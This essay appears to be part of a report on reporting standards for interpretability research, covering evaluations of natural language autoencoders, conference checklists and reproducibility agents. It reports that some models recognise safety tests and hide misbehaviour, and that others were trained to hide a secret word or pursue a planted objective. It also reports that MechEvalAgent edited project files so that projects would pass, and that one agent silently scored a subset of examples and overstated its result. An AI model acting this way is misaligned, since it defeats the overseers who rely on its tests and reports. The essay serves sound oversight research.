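Anthropic released its training code and NLAs for several open-weight models, so outsiders could test the method within months. Denamganaï cites an experiment that works like a null model, in which Zhang and Turner trained one NLA with a normal warm start and another with a warm start on false summaries. The normal NLA reached an FVE of 0.70 and the other reached 0.68. A judge found 92.4% of the normal NLA's claims implausible and 99.3% of the other's, so individual claims from either one were unreliable. A paper that reported only the FVE would make the two look almost equally good.

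In July, Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims in descriptions from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. He changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and called the claim grounded if the reconstruction got worse. The original descriptions reconstructed activations at 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of their 1,517 specific claims were grounded. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm to the reconstruction, but masking their content words ruined it, so the score seems to depend mostly on the general subject.

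The 2% is a lower bound. In a control, the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time, so it probably missed many grounded claims. A grounded claim can also be false. Dingeto built small artificial settings in which he knew the content of every activation. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which false wording helped the reconstruction. When he swapped in a reconstructor that had not trained with that verbaliser, the codes mostly stopped working, while true claims continued to help. Other authors could use this swap as a standard check.

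In October, Šekrst and Geld explained why such results are possible. They distinguish the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that says what it does. Suppose a description reads "words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'; the model is deciding to soften bad news". If the list of words is enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, the claim about softening bad news earns no reward or penalty, whether true or false. They propose printing the two parts in separate fields and marking the second as a hypothesis until someone has tested it by intervention. Their paper contains no experiments, and they present the example as a limiting case. Even so, the proposal would take almost no effort to adopt and would suit any tool that writes explanations.

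Under the standards, authors should also publish the error rate for claims about the input and treat it as a lower bound on the error rate for claims about the model's reasoning. Publishing the rate makes sense, but calling it a lower bound assumes that claims about reasoning are no more accurate than claims about the input, which nobody has established.

Denamganaï ran the experiment that this distinction suggests. For each of about 95 real conversations, he had a language model write a short true account of it and then edit the account into false rivals. One rival, for example, changed a story about "reality-shifting" to one about "time-traveling". A second language model read the NLA's description and tried to pick the true account. To allow for clues in the accounts themselves, he reran the test with a description from another conversation and calculated

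gain = (score − score with the wrong description) / (1 − score with the wrong description)

A gain of 0% means the description didn't help, and 100% means readers always chose correctly with it. Readers of the descriptions gained only 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B, while readers given the transcript instead gained between 92% and 100%. The descriptions helped much more with telling which conversation an account came from, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen.

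This test is harder than the use Anthropic recommends, because Denamganaï took one description from one token per conversation, while a careful auditor would read many and look for themes. Anyone could also learn the truths in this test by reading the conversation, so he ran a second test on whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which the transcript doesn't settle. A linear probe found this information in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Two other methods for turning activations into text did little better, so the weakness is not specific to NLAs.

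In the most favourable of the October papers, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined activations arithmetically, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and gave the result to released verbalisers for four models. The descriptions named the expected word, such as "queen", 80% to 87% of the time at the best token position, and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. When descriptions of the third word alone ("woman" in this example) never mentioned the expected word, descriptions of the combination still did so 77% to 82% of the time. The descriptions therefore reflect what is in the activation, not just an association with a related word.

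They then compared models' activations before and after fine-tuning. Descriptions of the difference revealed the secret word for most of the models trained to hide one. The method detected broader misalignment caused by fine-tuning better than a baseline without access to the model's internals, but worse than the best existing methods. These successes mostly concern single words and topics, which fits the view that NLAs are better at identifying content than at explaining what the model does with it.

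### Better evaluations from inside the project

The most thorough evaluation so far is *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), whose second author also co-wrote the original paper. Bazzani and Mossing trained each version of the tool with three random seeds and tested it on tasks resembling real audits. In one task, Qwen3-8B had to guess a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of a book. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, it guessed more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself, so the activations contained knowledge that the model could not report when asked.

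This is the clearest evidence so far that an NLA can add information beyond the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both had only the text. An auditor of a small model might do better by giving the transcript to a stronger model, although auditors of the most capable models don't have that option.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that a better FVE does not always mean a more useful tool. All their scores rose during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but scores for the period of a book and for methods of solving mathematics problems fell. A team that uses FVE to decide when to stop training could end up with a worse auditing tool.

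The tool's developers reduced false claims by adding a reward for accuracy, with a language model checking each description against the text. Applying the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged, so they used it only for the last 50 rounds. The finished tool made fewer false claims but detected artificially added concepts less often. Another test measured whether descriptions reveal that a model has knowingly made up a fact, and the judge had a false-alarm rate of about 1%. In a model of good reporting, the developers disclosed that they decided not to use this test to compare versions because the results varied so much between seeds.

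Their tool did not get better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise, although Denamganaï's probe found such information in two other models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studies the same problem with ordinary prompts by testing claims that a particular edit to a prompt will change how often a behaviour occurs. A claim counts as true if the edit changes the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if the change is no more than 15 points. Bazzani and Mossing report that NLAs and several other tools gave no advantage over reading the transcript.

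### A source of hypotheses

Anthropic's best defence is that it uses descriptions to generate hypotheses, which researchers then check by other means, so the descriptions don't have to be right every time. The wrong-language case needed only one good lead, and checking a few false ones would have taken the researchers some hours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also argue that a description written without a question is better evidence than an answer to a leading question. If researchers ask a tool whether a model represents the user as Russian, the answer may just repeat the suggestion, but in this case nobody had asked about Russian.

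On this view, the criticism of individual claims is largely irrelevant, and the follow-up studies test for a precision that Anthropic never promised. This defence works for the case studies, which all include a separate check, but less well for evaluation awareness. Šekrst and Geld point out that researchers can check hypotheses about ordinary behaviour but have no independent record of a model's hidden beliefs or aims. Researchers may therefore be unable to do the check in the cases that matter most to safety.

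Their objection is too strong if it means that none of the tool's descriptions can be checked. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden aim and see whether the tool finds it. They can also predict how a model will behave if a description is right, then test the prediction. Good results in such tests would justify some trust in the tool when the answer isn't known. Results so far are mixed, and the best-controlled tests used models much smaller than those Anthropic audits.

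A paper that defends its tool as a source of hypotheses should report the tool's hit rate, meaning the share of its suggestions that survive checking, and compare it with that of a simpler source, such as a language model that reads the transcript. This defence justifies using the tool to find leads, but not to rule things out. If the descriptions of a model's activations never mention deception, that isn't evidence of honesty until someone has measured how often the tool misses deception. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers used NLAs in the audits of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, so these numbers are now relevant to decisions about real products.

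### The completed checklist

This shortened version of the fifteen-item checklist covers the May paper and its announcement.

| Item | Disclosed | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claim wording | The awareness measure is relative, not a rate of belief. | The same limit beside the 26% in the announcement |
| Materials | Training code, prompts, and NLAs for open-weight models | Access to the Claude versions, so outsiders can't repeat the main results |
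| Changes of plan | A new clause in the auditing grader | Win rates under the old grader |
| Flow | Numbers of evaluations and of flagged Claude Code transcripts | Transcripts read for the case studies, and leads that failed |
| Method | The layer used in the audit, and the failure of a later layer to mention reward models | Win rate at a layer chosen without prior knowledge |
| Comparison | SAEs in the audit; a random direction in one steering test | A warm start on false summaries; for awareness, a probe or a direct question to the model |
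| Main metric | The any-of-50 rule, described as arbitrary | Rate per token, and results under stricter rules |
| Amount of data | 2 of 50 transcripts as the noise floor | A confidence interval for that floor; repeat training runs |
| Failures | False claims, weak steering, and a result that may not replicate | Error rate for claims about the model's reasoning |
| Displayed examples | Extracts labelled as curated | How the authors chose the cases |

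A few extra sentences or a new calculation from existing data would close several of the gaps. The error rate for claims about reasoning is the exception, because nobody yet has a good way to measure it on a production model.

A claim about Claude that fits the evidence could read:

Natural language autoencoders write descriptions that often identify the subject of an activation but contain many false details, so researchers should check each description before relying on it. For Claude Opus 4.6, references to being tested appear in the descriptions more often during some evaluations than during ordinary use, including evaluations in which the model never mentions being tested. It is unknown whether these references reflect a belief. In one model with a planted objective, AI auditors found the cause of its behavior in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool and in under 3% without it. The tool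 was applied at a layer chosen using earlier research.

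## Whether researchers, conferences and companies would follow the standards

No editor or reviewer had to approve Anthropic's announcement of its natural language autoencoders, so nobody could require the few extra sentences that would have filled its gaps. Other interpretability work needs approval from people who can set conditions.

| Who | What they can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
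| Conferences | Reject papers that arrive without a completed form | Check thousands of papers by hand, or reach work published elsewhere |
| Journals | Hold back an article until the authors supply what is missing | Reach the many results that appear only at conferences or online |
| Funders | Ask for a plan before the work starts and withhold later payments | Reach research that companies pay for themselves |
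| Companies | Apply a standard to their own posts and let outsiders test private models | Act as an independent check on themselves |
| Regulators and customers | Refuse to rely on a safety claim that lacks a proper report | Judge the technical details without expert help |

Regulators and customers matter more to whether companies follow the standards now that interpretability findings appear in safety audits. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, describes Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become better at recognising them. When researchers subtracted a direction linked to that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Readers of such an audit depend on the company to say how it chose the direction and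 what happened when it subtracted a random one instead.

The law does not yet settle what companies must disclose. The EU's AI Act requires some systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output, but Lan and colleagues point out that the Act leaves the required level of transparency unclear.

### What the NeurIPS checklist asks

Machine learning conferences have the most experience with compulsory forms. NeurIPS made authors complete a reproducibility checklist in 2019, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), and has since widened it to cover ethics and effects on society. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reprints the 2024 version, which has 15 questions. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a short justification. NeurIPS rejects papers that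 lack the checklist without reviewing them, according to the instructions reproduced in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), an interpretability paper. The conference publishes the completed form with the final paper.

Authors get mixed messages about answering "no". NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers for one of its tracks that a "no" is typically not a reason to reject a paper and that they should reward candour about limitations. But in its 2024 instructions, it warned authors that reviewers would not look kindly on a "no" to the questions about claims and reproducibility. In 2019, papers with more "yes" answers also tended to be accepted more often. Better papers may have had more "yes" answers to give, but the pattern still gives authors a reason to avoid "no".

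Several of the questions suit interpretability, such as whether the abstract matches the results, whether the paper discusses its limitations, and whether it reports error bars and shares its code. None covers how many features the authors searched, how they chose the displayed examples, or what score a random network would get. The team in the made-up references example could truthfully report error bars of about 84% to 98% around its 94%, and readers would still not know that it had picked the feature using the same answers it used to calculate that score. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) lists 22 concerns about how researchers evaluate models and finds that the NeurIPS checklist covers six of them.

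### How authors fill in the forms

The best evidence on the quality of answers comes from EMNLP, a conference on language processing that published the checklists of all its accepted papers in 2025. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) collected 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. Authors who answer "no" are supposed to explain why, but in the main track 44.9% of these explanations were empty or too brief to be useful. About 6% of the checklists contained contradictory answers. An example would be reporting that a study had no human participants but also describing how participants were paid.

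Authors could ignore an earlier version of this form even more easily. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) notes that authors had to say whether their paper included each piece of information, but did not have to include it.

Checklists may still improve papers by reminding authors what to write. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman et al., 2026) tested this by using language models to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of experimental papers that provided code and used open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Checklists cannot explain most of this improvement, because it began before the conferences introduced them. At NeurIPS, the share of papers with open code was rising by about five percentage points a year before the 2019 checklist and continued at the same pace afterwards.

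Descriptions of hardware are the exception, because the share of NeurIPS papers that included one had been rising by 0.8 points a year, and after 2019 it rose by 11.7. The study has no comparison group, but the sharp change in this one item suggests that a form can work when it requires a fact that authors already know and can state in a sentence. The number of features searched is such a fact, but authors would have to run a comparison with a random network before they could report it.

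### Whether the answers match the paper

Goldberg and colleagues built an assistant from GPT-4 that compared each checklist answer with the text of the paper. Researchers volunteered 234 papers they had submitted to NeurIPS. Most answers were "yes", but the assistant asked for improvements on between 8 and 13 of the 15 questions in every checklist. These requests don't show that most of the answers were false. Of the 52 researchers who described problems with the assistant, 20 called it inaccurate and 14 called it too strict.

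The experiment also showed that authors could easily fool such a checker. A second language model rewrote the justifications without changing the papers, and average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The second model invented a description of the hardware and a web address for code that did not exist, and the checker accepted both.

Whether the abstract's claims match the results is an especially hard question to check. *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), an earlier test of language models as reviewers, left this question out because the researchers could not determine the right answer without expertise in each paper's field. It is the most important question for interpretability because so many of the field's overstatements are in the wording.

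*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that a self-reported form "verifies intention, not execution", and that someone who invented their results could fill it in as easily as anyone else. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes one conference's attempt to go further, using an AI agent that starts from the authors' checklist answers, compares the paper with the submitted code, runs the code where possible, and sends the authors questions about any discrepancy. This resembles what the expert did in the CONSORT trial that clearly improved reporting. NeurIPS could not audit every paper this way under its current rules, because its *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) encourages authors to submit code but doesn't require it.

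### An agent that reruns interpretability studies

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent specifically to check interpretability research. MechEvalAgent reads the plan, the code and the report, and then answers yes-or-no questions under three headings:

- **Coherence:** whether the code follows the plan and the results support the conclusions
- **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs and a fresh attempt gives the same results
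- **Generalisability:** whether the finding holds for another model, new data or a related task

The team tested it on 30 projects. Human researchers wrote ten of them, and AI agents produced the other 20, half of which replicated known findings and half of which explored open questions. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check.

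These figures do not mean that 90% of interpretability findings are wrong. AI agents produced two-thirds of the projects. The team ran MechEvalAgent three times on each project and counted a check as failed if any run failed it. Some checks also concern tidiness, such as whether the code repeats itself.

One AI agent calculated its main score on only the first 20 examples without saying so. It reported 0.66, but the score on the full dataset was 0.72. Another wrote that its results "strongly" supported a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Among the human projects, one lacked the code for two of its paper's experiments. Someone reading only the reports could have noticed the −4.2%, but not the 20 examples or the missing code.

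Human experts who answered the same questions agreed with MechEvalAgent more than 80% of the time, but agreed with versions that could not run the code only about 45% of the time on average. This suggests that tools that judge a study only by its written account, including the small one that Lan and colleagues built, may be unreliable.

MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found, and 51 that they had missed, though it is less certain how many of the 51 are real problems. The experts rated its assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but all three were authors of the paper, and each project was examined by only one of them. In early runs the agent sometimes edited a project's files so that it could pass the project, and the team had to restrict its access. Tan, one of the authors, says in the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that they do not yet know how to evaluate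 such an evaluator.

MechEvalAgent saves enough time to matter to a conference. The experts spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project, and often more than three on those written by humans. MechEvalAgent usually needed less than half an hour for projects written by AI and about an hour for those written by humans. But it can examine only what authors submit. If a team tried 40 features and deleted the code for 39, rerunning the remaining code won't reveal the other attempts, so authors would still have to disclose how many features they tried.

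### Review that continues after publication

Many problems emerge only after publication. A commenter on the forum LessWrong retested the indirect-object circuit with a different method and found that it recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference. A reader of the paper would not learn this. In a proposal that appeared at ACL, the leading conference on language processing, in July 2026, Lan and colleagues call for a shared platform for such results. Researchers would post replications, failed experiments and small corrections there, and others could comment on a single graph instead of reviewing a whole paper.

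Anyone could also use the platform to propose a guideline, such as always running a certain test on a circuit, and others would argue for or against it with evidence from posted experiments. Auditors could then adopt the guidelines that hold up and read the arguments behind them.

A third part of the proposal is a system that would trace each claim to the experiments, graphs and assumptions it depends on. If one of these turned out to be wrong, the system would flag every claim that relies on it and alert the people following those claims. For example, when Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can activate a dormant pathway, the system would have warned researchers who had already published patching studies.

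Lan and colleagues illustrate an audit with an imaginary medical study in which researchers conclude that certain parts of a model detect signs of a heart attack. The auditors inspect the prompts, rerun the experiment on new ones and get similar results. They then notice that the researchers measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors instead use the difference between the logits for "urgent" and "not urgent", several of those parts have no effect or the opposite effect, so they reject the claim. Real audits would rarely reach such a clear verdict, because experts disagree about which of these metrics is right.

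Lan and colleagues answer five objections to their proposal, including the two about timing and changing methods. One objection is that standards restrict researchers. They reply that guidelines should be minimal and that the community should drop any that seem arbitrary. Another is that some ideas, such as steering a model "well", are too vague to standardise. They reply that a guideline need not set a threshold, and that authors can instead be asked to test on realistic tasks and, if they could not, to state how uncertain the result is.

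The platform's weak point is participation. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it has no users yet and that they have not worked out how to enforce guidelines. They hope to attract people with public profiles showing each researcher's reviews and replications, but that would work only if employers valued the profiles. Publication is a more familiar reward, and *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) reports that NeurIPS made an existing reproducibility challenge an official track in 2026, with accepted replications appearing alongside other papers.

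### Boilerplate, cost and exploration

The EMNLP results show that the fear of boilerplate is justified. Questions that require specific answers would help. An author can write "yes, see Section 4" without thinking, but has to give a number when asked how many features were searched. An author can still lie, but has to make up a figure that a co-author or an auditor might contradict.

A more serious objection is that small teams may lack the time and computing power to meet the standards. Filling in the fifteen items might take an afternoon, since the authors already know most of the answers, but training an SAE on a random network takes far longer. A student cannot run every baseline, as a company with thousands of GPUs can. If reviewers treat each missing baseline as a fault, the standard will favour the richest laboratories, whose private models are also the hardest for outsiders to check.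 Reviewers therefore have to accept "not done" as an answer, as the form does.

Standards could also slow exploration if authors felt they had to confirm every observation before sharing it. NeurIPS now lets authors label a paper "Concept & Feasibility" or "Negative Results", which gives tentative work a place, although the conference says it will set a high bar for both.

### Success on real tasks as the test

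The Google DeepMind team offers a different remedy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers fool themselves easily and should test their work on "proxy tasks", measurable tasks that stand in for a real safety goal. Its main example is the team's own work on SAEs in 2024. The researchers spent months improving reconstruction scores without knowing what a better score was good for, and learned far more when they tried SAEs on tasks. For instance, they had predicted that probes built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, which was mostly false. The team then gave SAEs a lower priority.

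On this view, a checklist for reporting autointerpretability scores would only make an unhelpful number more precise. A method has proved useful if it suppresses a model's awareness of being tested or finds a hidden goal that other methods miss. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites the Sonnet 4.5 audit as a case in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods, which disclosure about the complex methods would not have shown.

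The argument is right about usefulness. A team that wants to sell a lie detector should show that it catches lies. But authors can report task results as selectively as any others. The essay allows researchers to explore first and look for a task afterwards: "It's fine if the proxy task is post-hoc fit to your insights". Suppose a method is no better than a simple prompt, and each comparison has a 5% chance of wrongly showing that it is better. A team that tries ten tasks has about a 40% chance of at least one false success. If the team reports only the task where the method appeared to succeed, readers will think it passed a real test.

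The task can also be a poor stand-in for the goal, as the essay warns. A lie detector that responds only to thoughts like "I should lie now" would do well on a benchmark full of them but miss a model that deceives more subtly. Success on a task also does not show why a method works. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical blog post, yogesh argues that researchers have to choose between understanding the model and improving the metric. That is too stark, since the essay counts correct predictions about a model's behaviour as a proxy task.

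Proxy tasks and reporting standards therefore depend on each other. The essay already recommends that researchers try simple methods first and compare new methods with them. It would take little extra work to report how many tasks they tried, which ones failed, and whether they chose the successful task before or after seeing the result. They could then repeat the test once on new data.

### A short version and a full version

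The amount of reporting should depend on how people will use the result. An ordinary paper can use the fifteen items. The two versions below are a new suggestion for cases that need less or more reporting than that, and no conference or company has adopted them.

| | Short version, for a blog post or demo | Full version, for a safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The kind of claim and the exact model | The same, and the decision that depends on it |
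| Denominator | How many cases the authors tried and how many worked | Flow diagrams for both features and inputs |
| Examples | How the authors chose them | A random sample and several failures in full |
| Comparison | The simplest rival method, or "none run" | A null model and the cheapest rival method, on the same cases |
| Errors | The worst failure seen | Rates of missed cases and false alarms, with margins of error, on cases like those in real use |
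| Plan | Not needed | A public plan filed before the test, and results under other reasonable settings |
| Outside check | Not needed | A test on sealed data by a group that the company does not control, published whatever the result |

The short version should fit in a paragraph above the first example. For the made-up references, it could read:

"One feature in this chat model is more active when the model makes up a reference. We asked 400 questions, dropped 60 refusals, searched 16,384 features and read the passages for 20 of them. The feature we kept is active in 40% of the answers with made-up references and 7% of the others. We have not tested it on new questions or compared it with a simpler method. We picked the transcripts below because they are clear."

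This disclosure would take ten minutes to write, and the company would find it very hard to print beneath it the claim that "we can now see when a model is making things up."

A company of any size should follow the full version of the standards whenever it uses an interpretability result as a reason to release a model or tells customers they can rely on a tool. Even a perfect test result needs a margin of error, because a deception detector that catches all 50 lies in a test could still miss up to about 7% of lies in use.

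Companies will object that outside tests expose private models. They could let the outside group work on company machines under a confidentiality agreement, as long as the group can publish its score and describe its method. A company that refuses this can still publish the finding with the short version and state that it did not rely on the finding in any decision about releasing the model.
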